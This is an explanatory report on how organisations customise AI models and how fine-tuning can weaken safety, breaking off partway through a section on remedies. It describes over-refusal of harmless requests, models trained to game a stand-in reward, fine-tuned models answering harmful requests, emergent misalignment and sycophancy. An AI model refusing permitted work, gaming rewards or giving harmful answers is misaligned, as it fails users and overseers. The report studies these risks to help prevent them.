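# Risks when organisations customise AI models: internal bias, lost traceability and exposed data

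## How does an organisation change a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of written work, such as answering questions, drafting letters, writing code and sorting documents. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a company sets by training the model on a very large amount of text. Only a few companies build these models, but many organisations use them. Most of these organisations want something slightly different from what they bought, such as answers that follow their own rules or knowledge of products that no public text describes.

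An organisation customises a model when it makes any lasting change to how the model behaves in its own use, through instructions, documents, settings or further training. An instruction added to the start of ten thousand conversations counts as customisation, but a single question typed into a chat window does not, because it has no lasting effect. The company that built the model is its provider, and the model as the provider released it is the base model.

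A hypothetical insurance company with a few thousand employees pays for one model and uses it to answer customers' questions about policies and claims and to shortlist job applicants for the personnel department. Cloud services sell the tools for everything the company does in this example. The provider decides which changes to permit, while the insurer decides what to change and supplies the data. The insurer's employees write the instructions and choose the examples, and some of their own messages and past judgments become training material. Customers and applicants usually do not know that anyone has changed the model that handles their claims or applications.

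### Instructions, documents and filters

The shallowest change is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the organisation's software places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The insurer might tell the model to discuss only the company's own policies, to write in short sentences, and to offer a call-back before it mentions the complaints procedure. A customer would notice the short sentences but probably not that the call-back offer comes before the complaints procedure. For the shortlist, a different system prompt might tell the model to look for "steady employment history". Neither prompt changes the model's weights; each only adds the organisation's instructions to the start of the text the model continues.

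Retrieval adds documents to that text. Software cuts the insurer's policy booklets into passages and stores a numerical summary of each one's meaning. When a question arrives, the software uses these summaries to find the passages closest to it in meaning, then gives them to the model with the question. If the insurer corrects a booklet and updates the store, the next answer can draw on the correction. The big suppliers now connect retrieval directly to office files. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, reported that an index of documents held in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, had become generally available as a source for AI agents. Which files the model can read then depends on how the organisation configures access. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes a control that lets an organisation stop the Claude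 model from reading files with certain confidentiality labels. Anthropic says the control works on a best-effort basis.

Prompts and retrieval leave a model's weights unchanged, but they can change nearly everything a customer would notice. Microsoft's guide to fine-tuning states that they "do not change model behavior", which is true only of the weights. One line in a system prompt can make the model rank an applicant low, which harms the applicant even though the weights are unchanged.

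Content filters are separate from the model. A filter is typically a smaller classifier that scores the user's message, the model's answer or both for categories such as violence or sexual content, and blocks anything that exceeds a threshold. An insurer has a legitimate reason to adjust the threshold, because genuine claims describe burns, assaults and fatal accidents. According to Brady, Microsoft was adding customer-written rules to its filters, which it now calls guardrails, in a private preview in November 2026. Amazon also lets some customers adjust safety settings.

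### What happens in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which changes the model's weights. The most common form, supervised fine-tuning, uses requests paired with the answers the organisation wants. For the customer desk, the insurer could use archived questions paired with its best staff's replies. For the shortlist, it could use old applications paired with the recruiters' decisions.

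Suppose one training example asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe, and the ideal answer begins "Yes, after an excess of £250". The training software gives the model the question and the first words of the answer, "Yes, after an". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Say it gives "excess" a probability of 2 per cent, because in most of the text it has seen other words follow. The software turns this into an error by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

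error = −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.9

A probability of 100 per cent would give an error of zero. The software averages the error over all the answer tokens in a batch of examples and then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight

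The learning rate is a small number that the organisation or the service chooses. After many such steps, the model might give "excess" a probability of 60 per cent, which is an error of about 0.5. It will also tend to phrase similar answers the same way.

Two features of this procedure matter for most of what can go wrong later. First, it reduces the model's error on whatever answers the dataset contains, without separately checking whether those answers were fair or lawful. Second, the weights that produce the word "excess" are also used in everything else the model does, so training it on answers about burst pipes can change its answers on other subjects.

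Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, which for a large model demands a great deal of memory and produces a complete new copy. Many organisations train an adapter instead, a small set of added weights that leaves the base model's own untouched. The usual technique is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the original. When the model runs, it calculates with

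W + B × A

in place of W. Because B × A has the same dimensions as W, this small file can shift every one of the sixteen million entries, though only in patterns that eight columns and eight rows can express. So a small adapter does not mean a small change in behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells a fine-tuning service named Tinker, says its version of LoRA can match the output quality of standard fine-tuning, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

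The insurer could keep a separate adapter for each job and load whichever it needs. To save on testing and upkeep, it instead trains one adapter on both archives, so any later change to the adapter for the customer desk may also change the shortlist.

### Training on preferences and rewards

Sometimes nobody can write the ideal answer, but staff can say which of two answers is better. Preference fine-tuning uses that judgment. A widespread method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, in which, as Microsoft explains, the organisation supplies a prompt with one preferred and one non-preferred response. For each response the software compares the probability under the model in training with the probability under the model at the start, and calls the logarithm of their ratio the gain. The error is then

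error = −ln σ(β × [gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. At the outset both gains are zero and the error is −ln(0.5), about 0.69. It falls as the gap between the two answers widens. Only the gap counts, so training can succeed by making the rejected answer rarer without making the preferred one much more likely.

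An older approach first trains a reward model on people's preferences so that it can score answers, then trains the main model to give answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, so it takes less computing power.

That second stage is a case of reinforcement learning, and the score can come from something other than human preferences. The model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring function grades them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Customers of Google's cloud can write the scoring function in the programming language Python or have another model do the grading. *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services, gives the examples of chemistry software that scores molecular designs and a robotics simulation that penalises collisions. This approach is attractive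 when the result can be checked, but otherwise the organisation has to score a stand-in for the result it wants. If the insurer rewarded conversations that end without a transfer to a human, training would favour any reply that achieved this, whether or not the advice was good.

### Starting earlier, or taking the weights away

All of these forms of training start from a model that the provider considers finished. Providers build models in stages: pre-training on an enormous general collection of text, often mid-training on more selective material, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. An organisation can instead start from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through this process, and add its own data while the model still learns new subjects easily. This is called continued pre-training.

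Training a model further on company data alone can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses general abilities as it absorbs the new material. The standard remedy is to mix in general data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the legal publisher Thomson Reuters did this. The company used internal tests to choose Qwen, an openly available Chinese model. It continued pre-training on a mixture of 200 billion tokens, drawn from a much larger collection of legal, regulatory and news text, and then ran several rounds of post-training. The network-equipment maker Cisco did something similar on a smaller scale, training a model with 8 billion weights on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text.

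An organisation that starts before post-training also has to do some or all of the provider's usual work at that stage, including the safety work. AWS offers its curated training data partly for this reason. Its user guide for the service, *Amazon Nova Forge*, lists a toolkit for aligning the model with Amazon's guidelines during training.

Open-weight models give an organisation the most freedom. Anyone can download the weights and then fine-tune the model, train it further or edit the weights directly on their own machines. Amazon (2026) released one such model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 for software engineering and office tasks. Customers can download its weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models (Millward, 2026). An organisation that wants full control of a model no longer has to accept a weak one. On DeepSWE, a test of programming ability, Amazon reported a score of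 74.2 for Ergo and 71.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although Ergo scored only 65.4 on Amazon's internal software tasks, against 80.8 for Astra.

### Who can see a change, and how to undo it

| Method | What changes | Who can see the change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text placed before each conversation | Staff with access to the organisation's code or settings; usually not users | Delete or rewrite the text |
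| Retrieval | Documents that accompany a question | Whoever manages the document store; users only where the application shows its sources | Correct or disconnect the documents |
| Content filter | Thresholds and rules outside the model | Administrators and, where it hosts the filter, the provider | Reset the configuration |
| Fine-tuning on examples, preferences or rewards | The weights, or an adapter | Staff can inspect the data and test the result; nobody can simply read the change off the weights | Remove the adapter or return to the base model |
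| Training from an early checkpoint | Potentially all the weights, before the provider finished its own training | As for fine-tuning | Start again from the checkpoint |
| Downloaded weights | Anything | The organisation alone, unless it publishes the result | Go back to the original download; nobody can recall copies already passed on |

The last column somewhat overstates how easy it is to undo fine-tuning. An organisation can easily return to the base model if it kept the adapter separate or still has access to the original, but doing so discards everything the model learned from fine-tuning. If the insurer discovers that two hundred of its fifty thousand training examples were wrong, it cannot remove their effect the way it would delete a line from a system prompt. The reliable remedy is to remove the examples and train again.

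An organisation can own a customised model without being able to look inside it. When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the service makes a separate copy of the base model that only that customer can access, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024). This protects the customer's data from other customers but does not give the customer the model's weights. Info-Tech Research Group found that Amazon's documentation for Nova Forge describes no way to export them.

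System prompts, by contrast, are increasingly stored by the organisation itself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stored reusable prompts on its own platform for business customers until 30 November 2026. It has since withdrawn that feature and told customers to move the text into their own application code. Anyone who later needs to know what the instructions were on a given day now depends on how carefully the customer has kept its code.

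### What providers offer at the end of 2026

OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning of its models. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. This reverses OpenAI's 2025 advice to businesses, which, as the software company Tessl points out, likened fine-tuning to having a shop-bought suit tailored. Tessl attributes the change to better base models, which need less fine-tuning.

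Amazon and Mistral AI, a French developer, are selling deeper training to the customers who still want it. Nova Forge, which AWS launched in December 2025, gives customers access to checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models from the pre-training, mid-training and post-training stages. Customers can mix in Amazon's curated data at each stage, connect their own scoring functions, and run the result as a private model on Bedrock. The price at launch was $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). Reddit uses Nova Forge for content moderation, and AWS reports that one model is replacing several specialised ones there.

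Mistral's product, also named Forge, followed in March 2026 and likewise covers everything from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* presents it as a way to train on internal knowledge such as engineering standards, compliance policies and years of institutional decisions. The insurer's recruitment archive would fit the last of these. The main difference from Amazon's service is that customers can run Forge on their own computing clusters. Mistral then sees none of the data, its head of product told VentureBeat. These customers pay a licence fee and can pay extra for data preparation and for Mistral scientists to work alongside their staff. Early partners include the European Space Agency and the chip-equipment maker ASML.

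Microsoft is also expanding its customisation services, mostly through previews. In June, *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a service that applies reinforcement learning to a company's own data and processes inside that company's compliance boundary. Microsoft widened the private preview on 18 November. A second service, Programmed Training, lets customers write the training procedure while Microsoft runs the hardware. In February, the Microsoft blogger davevoutila (2026) told existing customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that they could continue training those two older OpenAI models.

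Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud says reinforcement learning for Gemini models has been in preview in its web console since September. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes a narrower offer, opened that year, which runs through Amazon and covers a small model from 2024. AWS still listed Claude 3 Haiku as open to fine-tuning in mid-2026.

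The insurer can buy every kind of change described above, and each can harm someone. Training can accidentally weaken the model's safety behaviour, reproduce old prejudices in the shortlist or store customers' confidential details in the weights. Someone can also deliberately remove safeguards by changing a few settings, and the model can reveal a connected file to the wrong person. If a rejected applicant asks for the reason, the company may be unable to reconstruct which model, data and instructions produced the decision, or to say who is responsible for it.

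## Does ordinary fine-tuning weaken a model's safety?

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety, but the size of the effect varies greatly, and some fine-tuned models score as safer than the models they came from. "Safety" here mostly means the tendency, taught in post-training, to decline harmful requests and answer risky ones with care. Researchers usually measure this by the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests the model declines. Safety drift is an unintended change in a model's safety behaviour caused by fine-tuning.

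The insurer has no obvious reason to worry about this, because its fine-tuning examples for the customer desk are polite replies about burst pipes and policy excesses. None of them explains how to make a weapon or poison someone.

### The 2023 finding

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can undo some of a model's safety training even if the people who fine-tune it have no wish to do so. In a 2024 summary of the work for policymakers, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on several popular datasets, meant only to make a model more responsive to its users, caused models to answer significantly more harmful requests than the base model did.

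*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four studies in which fine-tuning on only about 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. The paper explains that this kind of damage is hard to prevent because software that detects toxic text can screen out openly harmful training examples, but not harmless ones.

Researchers have therefore looked for less obvious properties that make some harmless examples weaken safety more than others. Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe earlier work by He and colleagues, who found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. Someone checking the insurer's archive for dangerous content would not think to remove a numbered list of the documents a claimant has to send. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After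 Fine-tuning* points instead to similarity between the new data and the data the provider used for safety training. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Misalignment*, tested whether linguistic features, similarity of meaning and toxicity in the training data correlate with how often attacks on the fine-tuned model succeed. Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, write that personal details in customer-support examples may also matter. Researchers have not yet found a single property that an organisation could check to establish that its dataset is safe.

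### Changes in both directions

The broadest evidence comes from *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the safety behaviour of 100 models. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use. Others were controlled adaptations of open models, which the researchers compared with their base models. None of the fine-tuning was intended to weaken safety. The researchers used both general and field-specific safety tests.

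They found large changes in both directions. A model would frequently improve on one test and get worse on another, and results differed substantially between tests on whether a given model had become safer. This complicates the lesson of 2023. An organisation that fine-tunes a model cannot assume that its safety has fallen, but it cannot rely on the provider's safety results either, because those results describe the model before fine-tuning. Khan and colleagues object that current governance practice typically assesses only the base model, as though fine-tuning would not change its properties. They argue for testing the fine-tuned model again in conditions that resemble its actual use.

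Language is one of those conditions. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes fine-tuning three families of open models, Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, on harmless data translated across nine languages. In some settings the models complied with adversarial prompts four times as often after fine-tuning. The result depended on the languages of both the training data and the test, and did not correspond to changes in measures of general ability. If the insurer trained its adapter on German letters but tested its safety in English, it could get a reassuring result that did not hold for its German customers.

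### Medical models and their bases

Medicine offers some of the most direct comparisons, because developers have published many medical versions of open models and researchers can put the same questions to each version and its base. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a medical version that its researchers built themselves by training a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The paper reports that this training cut the model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. The fine-tuned model began to answer questions such as how to synthesise illegal substances. Its score on a test of medical knowledge fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, so a hospital that checked only medical knowledge would not have noticed the drop in refusals.

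In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models in longer conversations. They had language models write requests that would violate 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines, then turned these into conversations in which a user begins innocently and escalates over three turns. Two separate models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The II-Medical models, which their developers fine-tuned from Qwen3, scored well below their base models at both sizes tested, and both had fallen under 4 by the third turn. Because the conversations are deliberate attacks, the scores are weak evidence of how often an ordinary patient would receive a harmful answer, but they do show that medical training made the models easier to persuade to give one.

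*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version that has the same architecture and number of weights. The medical version did worse on all six dimensions measured, including stability when given contradictory information and resilience to emotional pressure. Demographic fairness also declined.

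The widest range of outcomes appears in MedHarm, a test from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). Li, Sun and colleagues wrote its 1,100 dangerous medical questions in ten categories, such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. About 40 per cent of the questions use a professional pretext, such as needing the answer for a toxicology report. An automated judge marked an answer as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even partial or hedged.

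| Base or general counterpart | Medical version | Test and measure | Base | Medical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Clinical assistant | HarmBench refusal rate in *SafeTune* (higher is safer) | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | II-Medical-8B | Score from 1 to 10 in Liu and colleagues (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | II-Medical-32B-Preview | As above | 6.40 | 4.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical-Finetuned | Unsafe answers in Li and colleagues (lower is safer) | 1.6% | 4.8% |
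| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Aloe | As above | 1.6% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | As above | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Aloe | As above | 20.7% | 22.6% |

Every medical version in the table did worse, but the three Llama-3.1 models are the most informative because their rates of unsafe answers range from 4.8 to 61.2 per cent. The subject of the training data cannot by itself explain such a wide range among medical models from the same generation of Llama. How the developers trained each model, and what else they put into the dataset, must matter a great deal.

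Li and colleagues also conclude that medical training makes unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on, but their overall figures support this less well. They counted separately the unsafe answers that gave concrete, usable instructions. UltraMedical gave unsafe answers 61.2 per cent of the time and usable harmful instructions 47.5 per cent of the time, so 78 per cent of its unsafe answers contained such instructions. The share was higher for the general-purpose Qwen model, at 90 per cent. UltraMedical gave far more usable harmful instructions in total because it gave far more unsafe answers.

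The base models in the table are all open and have 32 billion weights or fewer. Fine-tuning may weaken safety training less in much larger current models, or at least affect it differently.

### Why two tests disagree about UltraMedical

Nakao and Takemoto (2026) reached a less worrying conclusion about medical training in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring a sounding alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. They also compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. Seven violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 45 per cent of the time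 (p = 0.451).

The averages hide large differences, and the results for UltraMedical models appear to contradict each other. These models did very badly on MedHarm but were consistently safer than their counterparts as robot controllers. Aloe did worse than its general-purpose counterpart in both studies, although MedHarm puts it far ahead of UltraMedical, which might seem to reverse the robot results.

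Differences in baseline safety probably explain much of the conflict over UltraMedical. On MedHarm, the general Llama model gave an unsafe answer to only about 18 of the 1,100 questions, so a medical version could get much worse but hardly any better. In the robot test, all 17 Llama models violated medical ethics in more than 60 per cent of cases, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove. Llama's safety training evidently worked much better on dangerous medical questions typed by a user than on orders given to a robot.

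The form of the answer also differs. In the robot test, a model had to reply with a command in a fixed computer format, choosing among 11 skills such as moving to a place or picking up an object. A medical model that had become worse at writing such commands might look safer because its harmful plans were badly formatted. Nakao and Takemoto also gave the models 270 harmless instructions to check that they were not refusing everything, but this check counted explicit refusals and would miss formatting errors. It is unclear whether this happened with UltraMedical.

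Both studies compare a medical model with a general-purpose "counterpart" from the same family, which is not necessarily the model its developers started from. If UltraMedical's developers began with Llama's pre-trained weights, before Meta added its own safety training, the rise from 1.6 to 61.2 per cent would show that nobody had trained the medical model to refuse, not that fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. Patients would be in the same danger either way, but the result would not be evidence about what fine-tuning does to a safe model.

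A statement such as "UltraMedical is less safe" is incomplete without the exact starting model, that model's score on the same test, and the required answer format. The insurer therefore needs to test the adapter on both customer letters and the shortlist, using the real system prompts, because a good result on the letters would be weak evidence of how it handles the shortlist.

### How far to trust the scores

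Even with the right baseline, a single safety score may not be repeatable. Fraser and colleagues varied seemingly unimportant details of the experimental procedure, and every change affected the safety results, often substantially. The effect also depended on the base model, the dataset and the number of epochs, or complete passes through the training data. An organisation that trains one adapter, tests it once and finds a refusal rate three points lower than before cannot conclude much, because it doesn't know how large a difference can arise by chance. To find out, it would have to repeat both the training and the test several times.

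Fine-tuning can also make safety tests unreliable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that training a model to give yes/no or multiple-choice answers can damage its ability to write coherent free text. If the insurer trained a model only on old job applications labelled "invite" or "reject", and then asked it how to fake a burglary, the model might answer "reject". Two automated judges could reasonably disagree about whether that is a refusal or just a habit from training. *Safety Measurements* found that the same harmless fine-tuning could appear to improve or degrade safety depending on the benchmark and the evaluator. It proposes always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, which tends to rise when answers are garbled. It also proposes rewriting the safety questions in the format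 that the model now uses.

Nearly all of these studies use automated judges because tens of thousands of answers are too many to read by hand. Liu and colleagues measured how well two of these judges agree. The correlation between their scores was 0.643 across some 155,000 single answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.975 across the average scores of the 22 models. Errors on single answers largely cancel out in an average, so a ranking of models is much more dependable than the score for any one answer. However, agreement between two language models does not prove that a doctor would agree with either. Some studies include human checks, but these can be small. Nakao and Takemoto read 45 answers themselves and found the automated scores broadly consistent with their own.

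These criticisms affect some of the medical results more than others. Judging errors and random variation could easily explain the difference between 20.7 and 22.6 per cent for the Qwen version of Aloe, which is about 21 questions out of 1,100, but they are very unlikely to explain a rise from 1.6 to 61.2 per cent or a loss of 29.5 points on HarmBench. These larger changes reflect a real difference in the models, and there are several explanations of how harmless training could cause it.

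### How harmless training reaches safety behaviour

At first sight, ordinary fine-tuning should not weaken a model's safety, because safety seems to depend on relatively few of the model's billions of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a carefully chosen 3 per cent of weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its capabilities intact. Every possible change to the weights can be treated as a direction in a space with one dimension per weight, and only a small group of directions affects safety much. If that group had 1,000 dimensions in a model with 8 billion weights, on average one eight-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie in those dimensions.

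An update with no component in the sensitive directions is orthogonal to them, or at right angles. Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject might well begin that way. Springer and colleagues argue that it does not stay that way, and the reason shows up in an example with only two directions. Let *x* be a direction that helps with insurance questions and *y* one that safety depends on, with both at zero before training. Suppose the error on the insurance data is

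error = ½(1 − x)² − c·x·y

where *c* is a positive number that says how strongly the two directions interact. Training moves each weight against the slope of the error. The slope along *y* is −c·x, which is zero at the start, so the first step leaves safety alone. But that step increases *x*, and as soon as *x* is above zero the slope along *y* is no longer flat. Now the insurance data themselves reward a movement along *y*. Early in training, *x* grows roughly in proportion to the training time *t*, the speed along *y* is therefore about c·t, and the distance travelled along *y* is about ½c·t².

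The remaining question is how much that distance costs. Near the starting point, the loss of safety behaves like ½λy², where λ is the curvature, a measure of how abruptly the model's answers change along the sensitive direction. Putting in the distance gives

loss of safety ≈ ⅛ · λ · c² · t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by sixteen. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models with any number of weights, in which the loss grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time during early training. This would explain why safety can look stable for a while and then fail quickly, and why repair methods that inspect only the first step, or block a fixed set of directions, protect less than they seem to. On this account, using a small adapter would not protect the model either.

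The proof makes the idealised assumption that the base model already gives exactly the answers its developer wants. Every departure from the base model then counts as a loss, so this form of the theory cannot account for the improvements that Khan and colleagues found in many models. Springer and colleagues say that their main results also hold under weaker conditions. The theorem defines "safety" as the probability that the model assigns to ideal answers, which is related to a refusal rate but not the same. The fourth power also applies only early in fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found that training for more epochs generally improved safety, for reasons that are not yet clear. The geometry explains well why damage is possible, but the formula cannot predict how much a given adapter will weaken safety.

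An older explanation is that a few examples in an otherwise harmless dataset pull the weights in a direction opposed to safety, and the model overwrites what it had learned. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that such examples are sufficient to cause a collapse but not necessary for one, so finding and deleting them may not prevent it. The paper proposes that the fine-tuned model still represents internally that a request is harmful, but changes in the late layers break the connection between that representation and refusal. The insurer's model would then tell a customer how to fake a burglary while still representing the request as harmful. The paper's geometric account is hard to combine with that of Springer and colleagues. It finds that safety training makes the relevant geometry flatter and more stable, and that fine-tuning sharpens it again in the late layers, whereas Springer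 and colleagues locate the weakness in sharp curvature that is there from the start.

### When narrow bad data changes behaviour broadly

The findings above concern harmless data. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model misaligned in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises the main experiments. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws, and it became misaligned on questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect nearly disappeared when they presented the same code as serving an educational purpose, so the flawed code alone cannot be the cause. What the model learns seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever is answering. Handing over dangerous code without warning implies a different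 character from teaching someone what to avoid.

The effect is often weak. Dickson repeated the insecure-code training on nine open models and found misaligned answers in 0.68 per cent of cases, against 0.07 per cent without the training. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format that programs use to exchange information, as many business applications do.

A model that resists harmful training in one subject may not resist it in another. Training on insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but Nghiem and colleagues made one of them misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice were among the most harmful subjects in their ranking across six models. They also found that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened models' resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they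 want to hear. Gulati and Raval found that misalignment in one model that handles images and text grew steadily with the size of the adapter.

The insurer's archive falls between these experiments and the harmless datasets. Nobody wrote it to mislead anyone, but over the years some employees will have told customers that a policy covered less than it did, and the archive does not mark those replies as mistakes. A handful of them among fifty thousand is a far smaller share than in a dataset made up of bad advice. If one branch had regularly understated coverage, though, the archive would contain consistent bad advice about money, which would make it more like the data in these experiments.

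## Can a model's safety be kept or restored after fine-tuning?

An organisation can often keep or restore much of a model's safety, but no known method works for every model, and some make the model less safe. The organisation can choose the training data with safety in mind, limit how training changes the weights, or patch the model afterwards. Its options depend largely on its access to the model. If the insurer fine-tunes through a cloud service that keeps the weights, it can add examples to its dataset but cannot patch the result, and it can limit changes to the weights only if the service offers that option.

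Researchers usually judge these methods by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. They also need to count false refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request. For example, a model that refused every question about house fires would do well on attack success rate but be useless to an insurer.

### Choosing and mixing the training data

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the organisation's own training examples. The training procedure stays the same, but the training error now rises if the model stops refusing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5 per cent of the data was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts.

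Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data can make a model more or less safe, depending largely on which examples the organisation chooses. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, with one safety example for every hundred task examples. Without any safety examples, Llama-3-8B had an average attack success rate of 20.2 per cent after fine-tuning. Random examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, cut this to 7.5 per cent. Random examples from another, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.2 per cent, an increase Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy data.

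Their own method, DataRx, looks for examples that teach the model something it lacks. It puts each harmful request to the model and records the answer. It then uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads text, to measure how closely an answer resembles known refusals rather than known harmful answers. The score of an example is

score = resemblance of the dataset's refusal − resemblance of the model's own answer

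A high score means the model currently handles a request badly. Training on the highest-scoring examples reduced attack success to 13.7 per cent with BeaverTails and 4.3 per cent with Aegis, and generally changed task accuracy by no more than about two points. Some of this gain comes from filtering alone, because DataRx considers only harmful requests paired with refusals. A simpler method that also kept only refusals, and balanced them across types of harm, had an attack success rate of 27.9 per cent with BeaverTails, still worse than adding no safety data.

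Zhang and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate tenfold usually improved task accuracy but made the model lose more of its safety. A team that adjusts its settings for accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose less safe ones.

Training a model on examples of refusals can also make it too cautious. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose false refusals nearly doubled when its developers added refusal examples without adding general ones, and general data fell from about 49 to 10.6 per cent of the training mix. A general-data share of about 40 per cent worked best, although some trials used only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts. The wording of the refusal examples also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that examples giving only the reasons for declining caused fewer false refusals than examples containing a refusal statement.

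It also helps to include harmless requests that look like attacks in safety training, so that the model learns not to refuse them. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights refused 74 to 84 per cent of such look-alikes after training only on attack prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless look-alikes to the training data cut this to between 30 and 51 per cent, but raised the attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. For the insurer, a suitable look-alike would be a customer's question about how burglars usually get past a certain lock.

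An organisation can also select its own task examples more carefully. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, treat this as a problem of spending a limited budget:

maximise −g·Δ, subject to ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ

Δ is the change in the weights and g is the slope of the error on the target task, so −g·Δ is the expected improvement. The matrix F measures how much a change in each direction would alter the model's answers to a set of reference questions, and ρ is the amount of alteration the organisation will accept. The software calculates the best permitted change and picks the training examples whose combined effect comes closest to it.

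In a medical experiment, SAFE-DRIFT lowered the model's truthfulness score by 0.038, compared with 0.062 to 0.083 for four other ways of selecting data, but it also raised medical accuracy less, by 1.5 points compared with 2.1 to 3.9. Jung and colleagues also derive a guarantee that, if the weights change only slightly, the average probability of any chosen kind of bad answer rises by at most about √(ρ/2). The medical experiment used ρ = 1, which permits a rise of 71 percentage points, so the measured results are much better evidence than the guarantee. The main tests covered bias, truthfulness and general ability but not refusals, so the method's effect on how the model responds to harmful requests remains uncertain.

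### Constraining the training

A second family of methods changes the training procedure. Suppose that at one step the insurance examples call for a change g in the weights and a set of safety examples calls for a change s. If g·s is negative, the two conflict, and learning about insurance would undo some safety. A technique called gradient surgery, which *SafeGrad* (2025) applies to fine-tuning, removes the conflicting part:

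new g = g − (g·s ÷ s·s) s

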